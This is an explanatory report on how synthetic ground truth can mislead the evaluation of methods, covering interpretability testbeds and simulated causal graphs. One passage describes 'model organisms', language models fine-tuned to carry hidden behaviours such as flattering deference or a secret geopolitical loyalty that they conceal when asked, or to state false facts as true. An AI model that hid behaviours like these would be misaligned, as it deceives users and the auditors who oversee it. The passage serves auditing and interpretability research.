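# How synthetic ground truth misleads, and what this means for testing interpretability methods

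## What is synthetic ground truth, and where does interpretability use it?

Synthetic ground truth is the right answer to a test problem, known to the testers because they built the problem from it. For example, to test a method for finding the causes of an outcome, researchers can invent causes, write a program that produces data from them, give the method only the data, and compare the causes it finds with the invented ones. The program is called the generator (other fields often call it a simulator), and the artificial system with its known answer is called a testbed. Several sciences test their methods this way, and several have found that success on artificial data did not carry over to real data.

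Interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs, relies on synthetic ground truth because no other kind is available for trained language models. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the model's millions or billions of numbers, and nobody has a reference for what those numbers mean. Suppose a method reports that a certain pattern inside a model represents "this text is in French". A researcher can check that the pattern appears on French text and that altering it changes the output. But she cannot look up whether the model really has a separate unit for French, or whether its unit is something like "French and formal".

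The same gap hinders work on improving these methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) write in *SynthSAEBench* that not knowing a language model's true features is a key obstacle to building better feature-finding tools. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. A procedure for checking claimed circuits would itself need to be checked against true circuits, which nobody knows for the models of interest. The problem is still open, and a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warns that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role, and that claimed circuits are hard to validate.

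### Features, superposition and circuits

A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, describes the list as a "residual stream" that every component reads from and writes back to. The components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at one position. Activations are the numbers at a given place in the network on a given input. If the stream is 768 numbers wide, each of its activation vectors is a point in 768-dimensional space.

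A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but a more precise definition has proved hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three. "Any function of the input" is too loose because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature, when that looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". "Any property that humans understand" is too narrow. They used the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and conceded that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition that a feature must both help to predict the concept and affect what the model does with it. In a testbed, the features are by definition whatever the builder put in, so this disagreement doesn't arise.

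Most work models a feature as a direction in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the contributions of the features add up, so that an activation vector has the form

$$a = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, though, and a network that uses them can represent more features than it has dimensions. This is superposition. Its price is interference: when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues argue that the price is low when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, since two sparse features seldom get in each other's way. One consequence is that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated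 things, so reading a network neuron by neuron does not work well.

A network represents features and uses circuits to compute later features from earlier ones. *CircuitKIT* defines a circuit as the subgraph of components causally responsible for a specific behaviour. To find one, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on an input, overwrite one component's activation with its value from a contrasting input, and measure how much the output changes. They then judge the circuit by its faithfulness, meaning whether the behaviour remains when they knock out everything else. Gupta and colleagues point out that the many ways to knock out a component give different results, so even in a real model, a circuit's score depends on which one the experimenter chooses.

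### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

The method that comes up most often in what follows is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an encoder turns an activation vector $a$ with $D$ dimensions into a vector $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $a$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

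$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $L$ entries of $f$ are the latents. The function $\sigma$ switches most of them off, either by setting negative values to zero (a ReLU) or by keeping only the few largest (TopK). Each latent $j$ owns one column $w_j$ of the decoder matrix, and that column is its learned direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \mathcal{S} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

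The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises having too many active latents. In the standard version, $\mathcal{S}$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. TopK versions drop this term because $\sigma$ already enforces sparsity. The optional third term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. No term measures whether the latents match the true features. Researchers hope that the directions that give the lowest loss, by reconstructing activations with only a few at a time, are the ones the network itself uses.

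Two scores need no answer key, so researchers can compute them on real models. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{\text{Var}(a)}$$

High explained variance alone is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. For example, an SAE whose latents are the positive and negative directions of the 768 coordinate axes reconstructs every vector perfectly, whatever the true features are. Its L0 of about 768 shows that it isn't sparse, which is why papers report L0 alongside explained variance. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, were among the first to try SAEs on superposition, and they found that a weak sparsity penalty can give low reconstruction error but poor recovery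 of the true features.

Recovery needs an answer key: planted directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$. The Conjecture researchers measured it with the mean max cosine similarity. For each planted direction they took the learned direction closest to it in angle, and then averaged those best cosines. With all vectors at unit length,

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; w_j^\top d_i$$

A value of 1 means that every planted direction has an exact copy among the latents. One latent may serve as the best match for several planted features, however, and surplus latents cost nothing. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is stricter. It pairs learned and planted directions one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs:

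$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} |w_j^\top d_i|$$

For example, suppose two planted features are perpendicular, and an SAE learns one direction halfway between them and a second perpendicular to both. The halfway direction has cosine similarity 0.71 with each feature, so the MMCS is 0.71. MCC can match that direction to only one feature, so the other pair scores zero and the MCC is 0.35. But MCC can also overstate recovery, because it divides by the smaller of the number of latents and the number of planted features. An SAE with 4,096 latents that exactly match 4,096 of 16,384 planted features scores 1, even though it misses three quarters of them.

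Cosines compare directions but don't measure when a latent fires, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and report F1. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses scores like these to test whether the indirect measures used on language models track true quality, which is only possible with a synthetic model.

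### Three kinds of testbed

**Toy superposition models** are very small networks trained on artificial sparse inputs to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave their reason for inventing the inputs plainly: there was no ground truth for features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is one feature. It is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m < n$ dimensions and tries to restore it:

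$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The loss is squared error, with each feature $i$ weighted by an importance $I_i$. One of the small models has $n = 20$, $m = 5$ and $I_i = 0.7^i$. Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the network, so anyone can read each feature's direction off the weights after training.

How the network represents features depends on their sparsity. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the $m$ most important features at any sparsity. The network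 learned these arrangements from features the experimenters chose, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

**Compiled transformers** have weights computed from a human-written program, with no training. The best-known compiler is Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built at Google DeepMind. It takes programs in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 so that each instruction corresponds roughly to something a transformer layer can do. This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

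```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1. The second builds a table that pairs each position with itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the marks over those positions. On the input "x a c x" the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps. First, it traces the program into a graph with one node per operation. Second, it lists the values that can occur at each node, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. Third, it translates each operation on single positions, like `is_x`, into an MLP, and each select-and-aggregate pair into an attention head. MLPs over categories work as lookup tables, and MLPs over numbers use piecewise linear approximations. Fourth, it assigns these blocks to layers so that each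 block runs after its inputs have been computed. Fifth, it gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network. Sixth, it writes out the weight matrices.

For the program above, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the encoded input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. One MLP and one attention head perform all the computation. Every dimension has a label from the program, so the ground truth covers both the features and the circuit.

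The key is good only while the weights stay as compiled. Lindner and colleagues also trained a projection that squeezes a compiled model into fewer dimensions. Their sorting program still sorted almost perfectly afterwards, yet it appeared to encode an intermediate variable in a different way, and the labels no longer described it exactly. They advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar. (Gupta and colleagues took another route to realism and trained 86 transformers to implement known circuits.)

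**Planted-feature benchmarks** come in two forms with little in common except the planting. In one form the builder samples activations directly from a formula. SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, starts from a dictionary of directions $d_i$ and makes each artificial activation as follows. A firing indicator $z_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Each feature that fires gets a magnitude,

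$$c_i = z_i \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

and the activation is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its magnitude, plus a constant offset:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b$$

The standard version has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 directions active at a time. A typical direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, so superposition occurs throughout. The builders set the typical length of the vectors to match one layer of Pythia-160m, a small public language model. They also let features fire together or depend on one another. The Conjecture researchers had earlier sampled a similar but smaller set with twice as many features as dimensions, which they called "fake" neural data.

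In the other form, the builder fine-tunes a real language model to have a known behaviour. Researchers call these models "model organisms". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user or a secret geopolitical loyalty, which the model does not disclose when asked. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two common recipes, training on transcripts in which the behaviour occurs and training on invented documents that describe it. The paper's own models state false facts about baking cakes as true, favour Italian food, or bring up submarines whenever a conversation is about military matters. The answer key is an English sentence describing the behaviour. The builders can measure how often the behaviour occurs, but they do not know which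 directions or components are responsible. A method passes if it leads an investigator to name the behaviour.

Toy superposition models and sampled activations both start from random sparse features, but only the toy model is a trained network. Training determines how it arranges the features, and a researcher can intervene on that arrangement and watch the output change. Sampled activations come from a formula, and no network produces or processes them, so it is meaningless to ask whether a network uses a recovered direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that recovering a plausible set of directions and showing that the model uses them are separate claims, and that only an intervention can tell them apart. Its experiments use a small synthetic model for this reason, and it presents its numbers as a calibration for the easy case.

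### Ways for a good score to mislead

On any of these testbeds, a method can score well for reasons that will not hold in a real language model. The score alone is not enough to identify the reason, but changing the test can help. Tracr, for example, aligns its variables with the coordinate axes. If a method fails after someone rotates the axes, which leaves the computation unchanged, it was relying on that alignment. If it fails only after someone packs the variables into superposition, the original test lacked a complication that real networks have. The Conjecture researchers could find the best sparsity penalty by measuring recovery of the planted features, but they noted that this isn't possible with real data. A method tuned this way scores well partly because the planted features were known in advance.

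The case of several right answers is a little different, because one method's lead over its rivals disappears once the scoring credits the rivals' equally correct answers.

The grouping in the table is this report's own, drawn from separate literatures, none of which uses the whole list. The rows can overlap, and one testbed can have several of these problems at once.

| Source of failure | Where the success comes from | Change that would make it disappear |
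|---|---|---|
| Exploitable regularity | The generator left a pattern that reveals the answer | Remove the giveaway |
| Shared assumption | The generator and the method rest on the same assumption, such as features being straight directions | Break the assumption |
| Missing nuisance structure | The testbed lacks complications that would hamper the method in a real network | Add nuisance structure |
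| Leakage | Information about the answer reaches the method through fitting, tuning or evaluation | Wall off the answer |
| Several right answers | The answer key lists one of several equally correct answers, and the method happens to return that one | Accept an equivalent answer |
| Authors choosing their own test | The method's authors picked settings that suit it | Let an outsider choose the settings |

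## How did simulated causal graphs give away their own answers?

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data alone which variables cause which. Experiments would be more reliable, but they can be expensive, unethical or impossible. A researcher starts with a table of measurements, such as the levels of eleven proteins in many cells, and wants a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Most methods assume that no variable causes itself, even indirectly, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

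The task is hard because a correlation has no direction. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z. Then X and Z are correlated, but the correlation vanishes once one holds Y fixed. The reversed chain, in which Z causes Y and Y causes X, produces the same pattern. A collider, X → Y ← Z, is easier to identify because X and Z are independent until one fixes Y, and no other arrangement of arrows along the same two links has that pattern. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and for linear relationships with Gaussian noise, one can generally identify only the class from the data. To distinguish graphs within a class, a method needs an extra assumption, such as that the noise has the same variance in every variable.

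Real data with a known causal graph are scarce. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, note that researchers rarely know the mechanisms with certainty for more than a few variables. They therefore test methods on simulated graphs. The usual generator draws a random undirected graph, puts the variables in some order, and points every edge from the earlier variable to the later one. It gives each arrow a random weight, typically between 0.5 and 2 in size and of either sign. Then it computes each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes (its parents) plus independent noise:

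$$X_j = \sum_{i \in \text{parents}(j)} w_{ij} X_i + N_j$$

In 2018 Zheng and colleagues introduced NOTEARS, which chooses a graph's weights to minimise squared prediction error under a smooth constraint that only acyclic graphs satisfy, so ordinary gradient-based optimisation can replace a search through an enormous number of graphs. GOLEM, from 2020, uses a likelihood instead of the squared error. On simulated data, both methods recovered graphs very close to the true ones, even in settings that violated their assumptions.

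### Why the effect has the larger variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to the variances of the variables. Two variables are enough to see how. Let A cause B with weight $w$, so that $A = N_A$ and $B = wA + N_B$. The noise terms are independent, so their contributions to the variance of B add up:

$$\text{Var}(B) = w^2\,\text{Var}(N_A) + \text{Var}(N_B)$$

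B therefore has the larger variance exactly when

$$(1 - w^2)\,\text{Var}(N_A) < \text{Var}(N_B)$$

If $w$ is 1 or more in size, the left side is zero or negative, so the condition holds. If the two noise variances are equal, it holds for any non-zero weight. It fails only when the weight is less than 1 in size and B's own noise variance is sufficiently smaller than A's. With $w = 0.5$ and $\text{Var}(N_A) = 1$, the order ties if B's noise variance is 0.75 and flips if it is lower.

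A method that minimises squared error will pick up on this. The error of the model "X causes Y" is the variance of X, which the model leaves unexplained, plus the variance of Y that remains after regressing Y on X. If $\rho$ is the correlation between A and B, the two candidate models have errors

$$\text{MSE}(A \to B) = \text{Var}(A) + (1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(B)$$

$$\text{MSE}(B \to A) = \text{Var}(B) + (1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(A)$$

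The model with the higher-variance variable as the effect has the smaller error. With unit weight and unit noise, A has variance 1 and B has variance 2, so the errors are 2 for the true direction and 2.5 for the false one. If A is recorded in units ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100 and the errors become 101 and 52. Choosing the smaller error now gives the false direction, even though the causal system hasn't changed. Reisach and colleagues stress that for real measurements there is often no canonical choice of unit, for example between metres and yards or between yuan and dollars.

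To measure how far a whole graph has this property, they defined varsortability. It compares the variances at the two ends of every directed path:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,\,j,\,k)\,\in\,P} \text{inc}\big(\text{Var}(X_i),\ \text{Var}(X_j)\big)$$

The list $P$ has one entry $(i, j, k)$ whenever some directed path of $k$ arrows leads from $X_i$ to $X_j$, and $|P|$ is its length. The function inc is 1 if the variance rises from the start of the path to its end, 0 if it falls, and 1/2 if it stays the same. For a chain A → B → C with variances 1, 3 and 2, the variance rises from A to B and from A to C but falls from B to C, so $v = 2/3$. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0 means that it gives the exact reverse. Guessing would give 0.5.

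The usual settings make high values likely. When weights are uniform between 0.5 and 2 in size, two thirds of them exceed 1, which guarantees that variance rises from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues calculate that, for their noise settings, the probability of a rise is above 0.93 when the cause has no causes of its own. Variance also accumulates along longer paths, and independently drawn weights seldom cancel it.

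### A baseline that only sorts

If variance gives the causal order, very little causal reasoning is necessary. Reisach and colleagues turned this into a trivial baseline called sortnregress, which has two steps:

1. Sort the variables by increasing variance.
2. Regress each variable on all those before it in the order, with a penalty (the Lasso) that sets weak coefficients to zero. Draw an arrow for each coefficient that remains.

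They then repeated the kind of experiment on which NOTEARS and GOLEM had done well. The graphs had 10, 30 or 50 variables and were either Erdős–Rényi graphs, where every edge is equally likely, or scale-free graphs, where a few variables have many neighbours. The noise was Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel. Each dataset had 1,000 samples, and they ran each setting ten times. Every dataset had a raw version and a standardised one, with each variable rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. They scored each method by how many edges had to be added, deleted or reversed to match the true graph, and by how well its graph predicted the effects of interventions.

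Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in all these settings. On the raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. On the standardised data, it did no better than a random ordering, because standardising makes all the variances equal. NOTEARS, the equal-noise version of GOLEM, and a simple greedy search that also minimises squared error all did far worse on the standardised data too. Non-linear simulations had a similar weakness. An even cruder procedure, which sorts by variance and draws every possible arrow from lower to higher, averaged 7.7 intervention errors on sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs, against 27.9 for a random order.

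How the optimisers use the variance is less certain. Reisach and colleagues conjecture that the first few gradient steps are responsible, because NOTEARS starts from an empty graph and an arrow into a high-variance variable removes more error than the opposite arrow. The ban on cycles would then keep the opposite arrow out. Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, report that Ng and colleagues objected, constructing cases where such methods do badly despite high varsortability. Ng and colleagues instead attributed the collapse to NOTEARS's assumption of equal noise variances. Standardising divides each variable's noise by a different number, so the method should not be expected to work afterwards.

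On that account, the method succeeded because the generator supplied roughly the noise that the method assumes. One result favours the gradient explanation. GOLEM has a version that allows unequal noise, and according to the gradient analysis, high varsortability should push this version's early steps the wrong way. This version did improve after standardisation, which an account based on violated equal-noise assumptions doesn't explain. On either account, though, the good scores depended on a data scale that may be arbitrary in practice, and this dependence is what matters to a user.

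Reisach and colleagues also measured varsortability in real data, using a well-known protein-signalling dataset from Sachs and colleagues. It was 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across resamples, and no group of methods consistently outperformed the others on either raw or standardised data. A single network of eleven proteins can't establish what is typical, but this result does show that a varsortability of 0.94 isn't a safe default assumption.

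### What standardising leaves behind

Standardising the data looks like the obvious repair, since it makes all variances equal and sets varsortability to exactly 0.5. A chain of three variables shows why it isn't enough. Let every weight be 1 and every noise term have variance 1:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_3 = X_2 + N_3$$

Each variable inherits all the variance of the one before and adds 1, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3. The correlations between neighbours are

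$$\text{Corr}(X_1, X_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \cdot 2}} \approx 0.71, \qquad \text{Corr}(X_2, X_3) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \cdot 3}} \approx 0.82$$

Rescaling a variable doesn't change its correlations, so after standardisation they still rise from 0.71 to 0.82 in the causal direction. The same accumulation as before causes this rise. Every variable receives the same amount of fresh noise, but that noise is a smaller share of the total further down the chain, so each variable correlates more strongly with its parent.

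Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that a rule based on this pattern orients chains better than chance on standardised data. The rule can still get the direction wrong, because a chain running from $X_3$ to $X_1$ with unit noise and weights of about 1.41 and then 0.58, both within the usual range, would give exactly the same correlations. The two chains belong to the same equivalence class, so no amount of Gaussian data could tell them apart. The rule works because a generator that draws weights independently produces rising correlations more often than falling ones, so its accuracy depends on how the generator draws weights.

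Two years later, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended the idea to whole graphs. In the chain above, the causes explain none of the variance of $X_1$, half that of $X_2$ and two thirds that of $X_3$. Nobody can compute these shares without knowing the causes, so the 2023 paper uses a stand-in, the coefficient of determination from a regression of each variable on all the others:

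$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(X_j - \hat{X}_j)}{\text{Var}(X_j)}$$

where $\hat{X}_j$ is the prediction. R²-sortability is the varsortability formula with $R^2$ in place of variance. The stand-in is imperfect. In the three-variable chain the values are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.67, because the middle variable has informative neighbours on both sides, and R²-sortability is only 2/3. In a longer chain of this kind, though, $R^2$ rises at every step except the last.

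The corresponding baseline, R²-SortnRegress, sorts by $R^2$ and then regresses as before. It matched and sometimes beat established algorithms on common benchmarks. Standardising the data does not affect it, and by 2023 many researchers were standardising their synthetic data because of the 2021 result. Reisach and colleagues also proved that with large enough weights $R^2$ tends to 1 along a chain, so variables far downstream become almost exact functions of their parents. The 2023 paper left open how common high R²-sortability is in real data.

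### Repairing the equations

Rescaling finished data cannot undo the accumulation, so later fixes change how the data are generated. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) proposed the internally standardised structural causal model, or iSCM. It generates variables in causal order, computing each from its parents plus noise and standardising it before computing the next. Each variable therefore has variance 1 when its children are computed, however long the chain above it. The table applies this to the chain with unit weights and unit noise.

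| Version of the chain | Variances | Neighbour correlations | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1, 2, 3 | 0.71, 0.82 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.67 |
| Standardised afterwards | 1, 1, 1 | 0.71, 0.82 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.67 |
| iSCM | 1, 1, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 |

In the iSCM chain, the correlation across an arrow depends only on that arrow's weight. Reversing the chain and its weights gives the same data, so the data don't reveal the direction, as should be the case for graphs in the same equivalence class. Ormaniec and colleagues proved more generally that if a linear iSCM's graph is a forest (a graph without loops of any kind), even someone who knows the range of the weights cannot identify it beyond its class. Ordinary models standardised afterwards, by contrast, can be partly identifiable.

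iSCMs are a less reliable fix for graphs that are not forests. Ormaniec and colleagues found that iSCMs were mostly not R²-sortable on common graph families. Herman and colleagues found a mild reverse pattern, with $R^2$ falling along the causal order, which was stronger in denser graphs. A 2026 study by Reisach's group, discussed below, found high R²-sortability in iSCM data. The studies used different graph sizes and weights, which may explain the disagreement, but it suggests that a claim to have removed R²-sortability holds only for the settings tested.

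Herman and colleagues asked which patterns a sensible generator should produce, because they thought it a mistake to remove one pattern at a time. They argued against varsortability on the grounds that scientists choose which variables to include. If a scientist drops the first variable from the chain with variances 1, 2 and 3, the second becomes the start of the chain, but its variance is still 2. Since the modeller partly decides how many ancestors a variable has, a physical quantity like variance should not depend on that number. They derived three requirements. All variables should have unit variance. The distribution of a variable's parameters, up to a common scaling, should depend only on how many parents it has. And the ratio of causal influence to noise should be able to take any positive value, whereas in an iSCM with the usual weights it stays between 0.5 and 2.

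Their generator, UUMC (for "unitless, unrestricted, Markov-consistent"), meets all three. For each variable, it draws a random coefficient for each parent, then draws the share of variance the parents should explain, and scales the coefficients and noise to match. Because parents may be correlated, it then divides everything by the resulting standard deviation. Varsortability is neutral on average. A mild reverse $R^2$-sortability remains, and Herman and colleagues argue that it should. A common cause with many effects is easy to reconstruct from them because the noise in the separate effects averages out, whereas a common effect of many causes has its own noise, which can't be predicted from those causes. Causes therefore tend to have slightly higher $R^2$ than effects.

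When they ran NOTEARS on their own generator and on four earlier repairs, it lost its large lead every time.

### A giveaway in the graphs themselves

All of these repairs change the equations but not the random graphs. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied the graphs in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*. They define a variable's relatives as all descendants of its ancestors, counting every variable as its own ancestor and descendant. These are essentially the variables it is correlated with.

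The number of relatives never falls along a causal path. If X is an ancestor of Y, every ancestor of X is also an ancestor of Y, so every relative of X is a relative of Y. The number can stay the same, as in the three-variable chain, where each variable is related to all three. It rises when a new cause enters the path. In the collider X → Y ← Z, X and Z each have two relatives (itself and Y) and Y has three, so sorting by number of relatives correctly puts Y last.

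Rel-sortability is the share of arrows along which the number of relatives rises, with ties counting one half, so it cannot fall below 0.5. In Erdős–Rényi graphs it is high when there are roughly one to five arrows per variable, a range that includes many published simulations. It is lower in very sparse graphs, because variables have few relatives, and in very dense ones, because nearly all variables are related to each other.

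To use this property without knowing the graph, Reisach and colleagues count how many other variables each variable is significantly correlated with, sort the variables by that count, and regress as in the earlier baselines. They tested this on data standardised after simulation and on data from iSCM, UUMC and another scheme called DaO. On standardised and iSCM data with one or two arrows per variable, it did nearly as well as the best algorithm they ran. Changing the weights or noise cannot remove the property, because it belongs to the graph.

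Unlike variance, which can suggest the wrong causal order when units change, the true number of relatives is at worst uninformative. Legitimate methods also use this kind of information. Reisach and colleagues prove that when rel-sortability is exactly 1, the equivalence class contains only the true graph, so the independences alone determine every arrow. The concern is that benchmarks may consist mostly of easy graphs.

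It is unclear whether real graphs are harder. Across eleven graphs of real systems, rel-sortability ranged from 0.50, the lowest possible value, to 0.96. The Sachs protein network and a four-variable network both scored 0.50, while a complete production line with 98 variables and a network of 223 variables both scored 0.96. Reisach and colleagues emphasise this spread, which standard simulations don't reproduce. But all four graphs with more than 30 variables scored 0.86 or higher, so for large systems the random graphs may be less unrealistic than the range suggests, though eleven hand-picked graphs can't settle the question.

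They tentatively propose drawing graphs that unfold in time. The method starts with a graph that may contain cycles, copies every variable at successive time points, and lets arrows run only from one time point to the next. If every variable in a connected part of the original graph can influence every other, then after a few steps they all share the same relatives, and rel-sortability approaches 0.5 as the time span grows.

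### Artefact or assumption?

Until then, each time researchers found a pattern that gave away the answer, they had tried to remove it. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, question whether removal is the right response. Weichwald co-wrote all three sortability papers, so the criticism doesn't come from someone defending a method that lost its lead.

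Kugler and colleagues argue that every causal discovery method relies on assumptions the data often cannot confirm. Standard ones include equal noise variance and faithfulness, the assumption that causal connections never cancel out so exactly that they look like independence. "Varsortability equals 1" is the same kind of assumption, and if it is true, sorting and regression recover the graph. Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason for the field to accept some of these assumptions and treat others as contamination. Herman and colleagues reject varsortability, but they lend this argument some support by observing that methods assuming equal noise variances also implicitly assume sortability.

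Kugler and colleagues also argue that repairs introduce new problems. Standardising inside the generator confines the effective weights to a smaller region, closer to models in which real dependencies almost vanish. Methods that rely on detecting dependencies may then perform worse for a reason unrelated to their quality. They conjecture that artefacts can only be relocated, because any restriction on the models leaves out regions where other algorithms would do better.

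Their empirical argument is that some real data may be sortable. They cite Lohse and Wahl, who adapted the measures to time series and applied them to two real sources with known causal structure. One was river flow, where the course of the water fixes the direction of cause, and the other was the Causal Chamber, a physical apparatus whose causal connections the experimenter controls. Varsortability was close to 1 in the Chamber data and close to 0 in the river data, while $R^2$-sortability was near 0 for some Chamber datasets and near 1 for some rivers. Lohse and Wahl conclude that scales may carry real causal information and that discarding them as arbitrary may be premature.

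That conclusion seems right, but it supports varsortability as an assumption less than the citation suggests. Sorting by increasing variance would recover the causal order in the Chamber but almost exactly reverse it in the rivers, so a user would have to know beforehand which kind of system she had. Herman and colleagues cite the same two datasets for the opposite purpose, as a sign that the uniform tendency in simulations is unrealistic. Reisach and colleagues gave an example in 2021 of an effect that may vary less than its cause. A dart player's distance from the board influences how far the dart lands from its target, and the second distance may vary less even though both are in centimetres. Lohse and Wahl measured average varsortability of 0.90 to 0.91 in partly simulated datasets from a 2019 climate competition, but this does not settle the matter, because the data came from models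 fitted to climate simulations and the fitting may have contributed to the pattern.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Nobody defends a benchmark in which varsortability is high and unreported, and Kugler and colleagues accept that whether varsortability is legitimate depends on the application. They want benchmarks to vary such properties gradually and show where each method fails. In one experiment, they increased varsortability by raising the minimum weight on chains of 20 variables. The variance-sorting baseline improved steadily, while two methods that don't use variance as a cue stayed level.

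## Do interpretability testbeds contain similar giveaways?

Standardising simulated causal data showed which methods had relied on variance. Researchers can check interpretability testbeds the same way, by removing the suspected cue, keeping the task the same, and measuring again. Keeping the task the same is harder than removing the cue, because removing a cue from a neural network often changes what the network does.

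### Toy models

In the toy superposition model, each input coordinate is one feature, so each column of the weight matrix $W$ belongs to one feature. This is convenient for methods that try to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which trains a set of components to add up to the original weights. A few components must be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each must be simple, meaning low-rank and confined to few layers.

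For the toy model, Braun and colleagues took the right answer to be one component per feature, equal to $W$ with all columns but that feature's set to zero. APD came very close, with a mean max cosine similarity of 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in ten. But anyone who cut $W$ into its columns would score exactly 1 without analysing the network. APD's training conditions don't refer to columns, so nothing suggests that it takes this shortcut, and the giveaway is only plausible. One could check for it by rotating the inputs and adjusting $W$ to compensate, which would spread each mechanism over many columns.

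A second model in the same paper does contain a demonstrated problem. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero at any time, and must output

$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for each one. The network first gives each input a fixed random direction in a residual stream 1,000 numbers wide. An MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and the network then reads the answers off along the same 100 directions. The stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLP only has to supply the ReLUs. It needs 100 of them and has 50 neurons.

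The obvious solution is to give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the rest. When an ignored input is active, its squared error is $x^2$ half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 1/6. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the error per active input is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the inputs alike, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, in which sparse inputs let a network share neurons between functions, but they could not determine whether it did. APD found a component for each of the 100 inputs, which Braun and colleagues counted as one of its successes at recovering known mechanisms.

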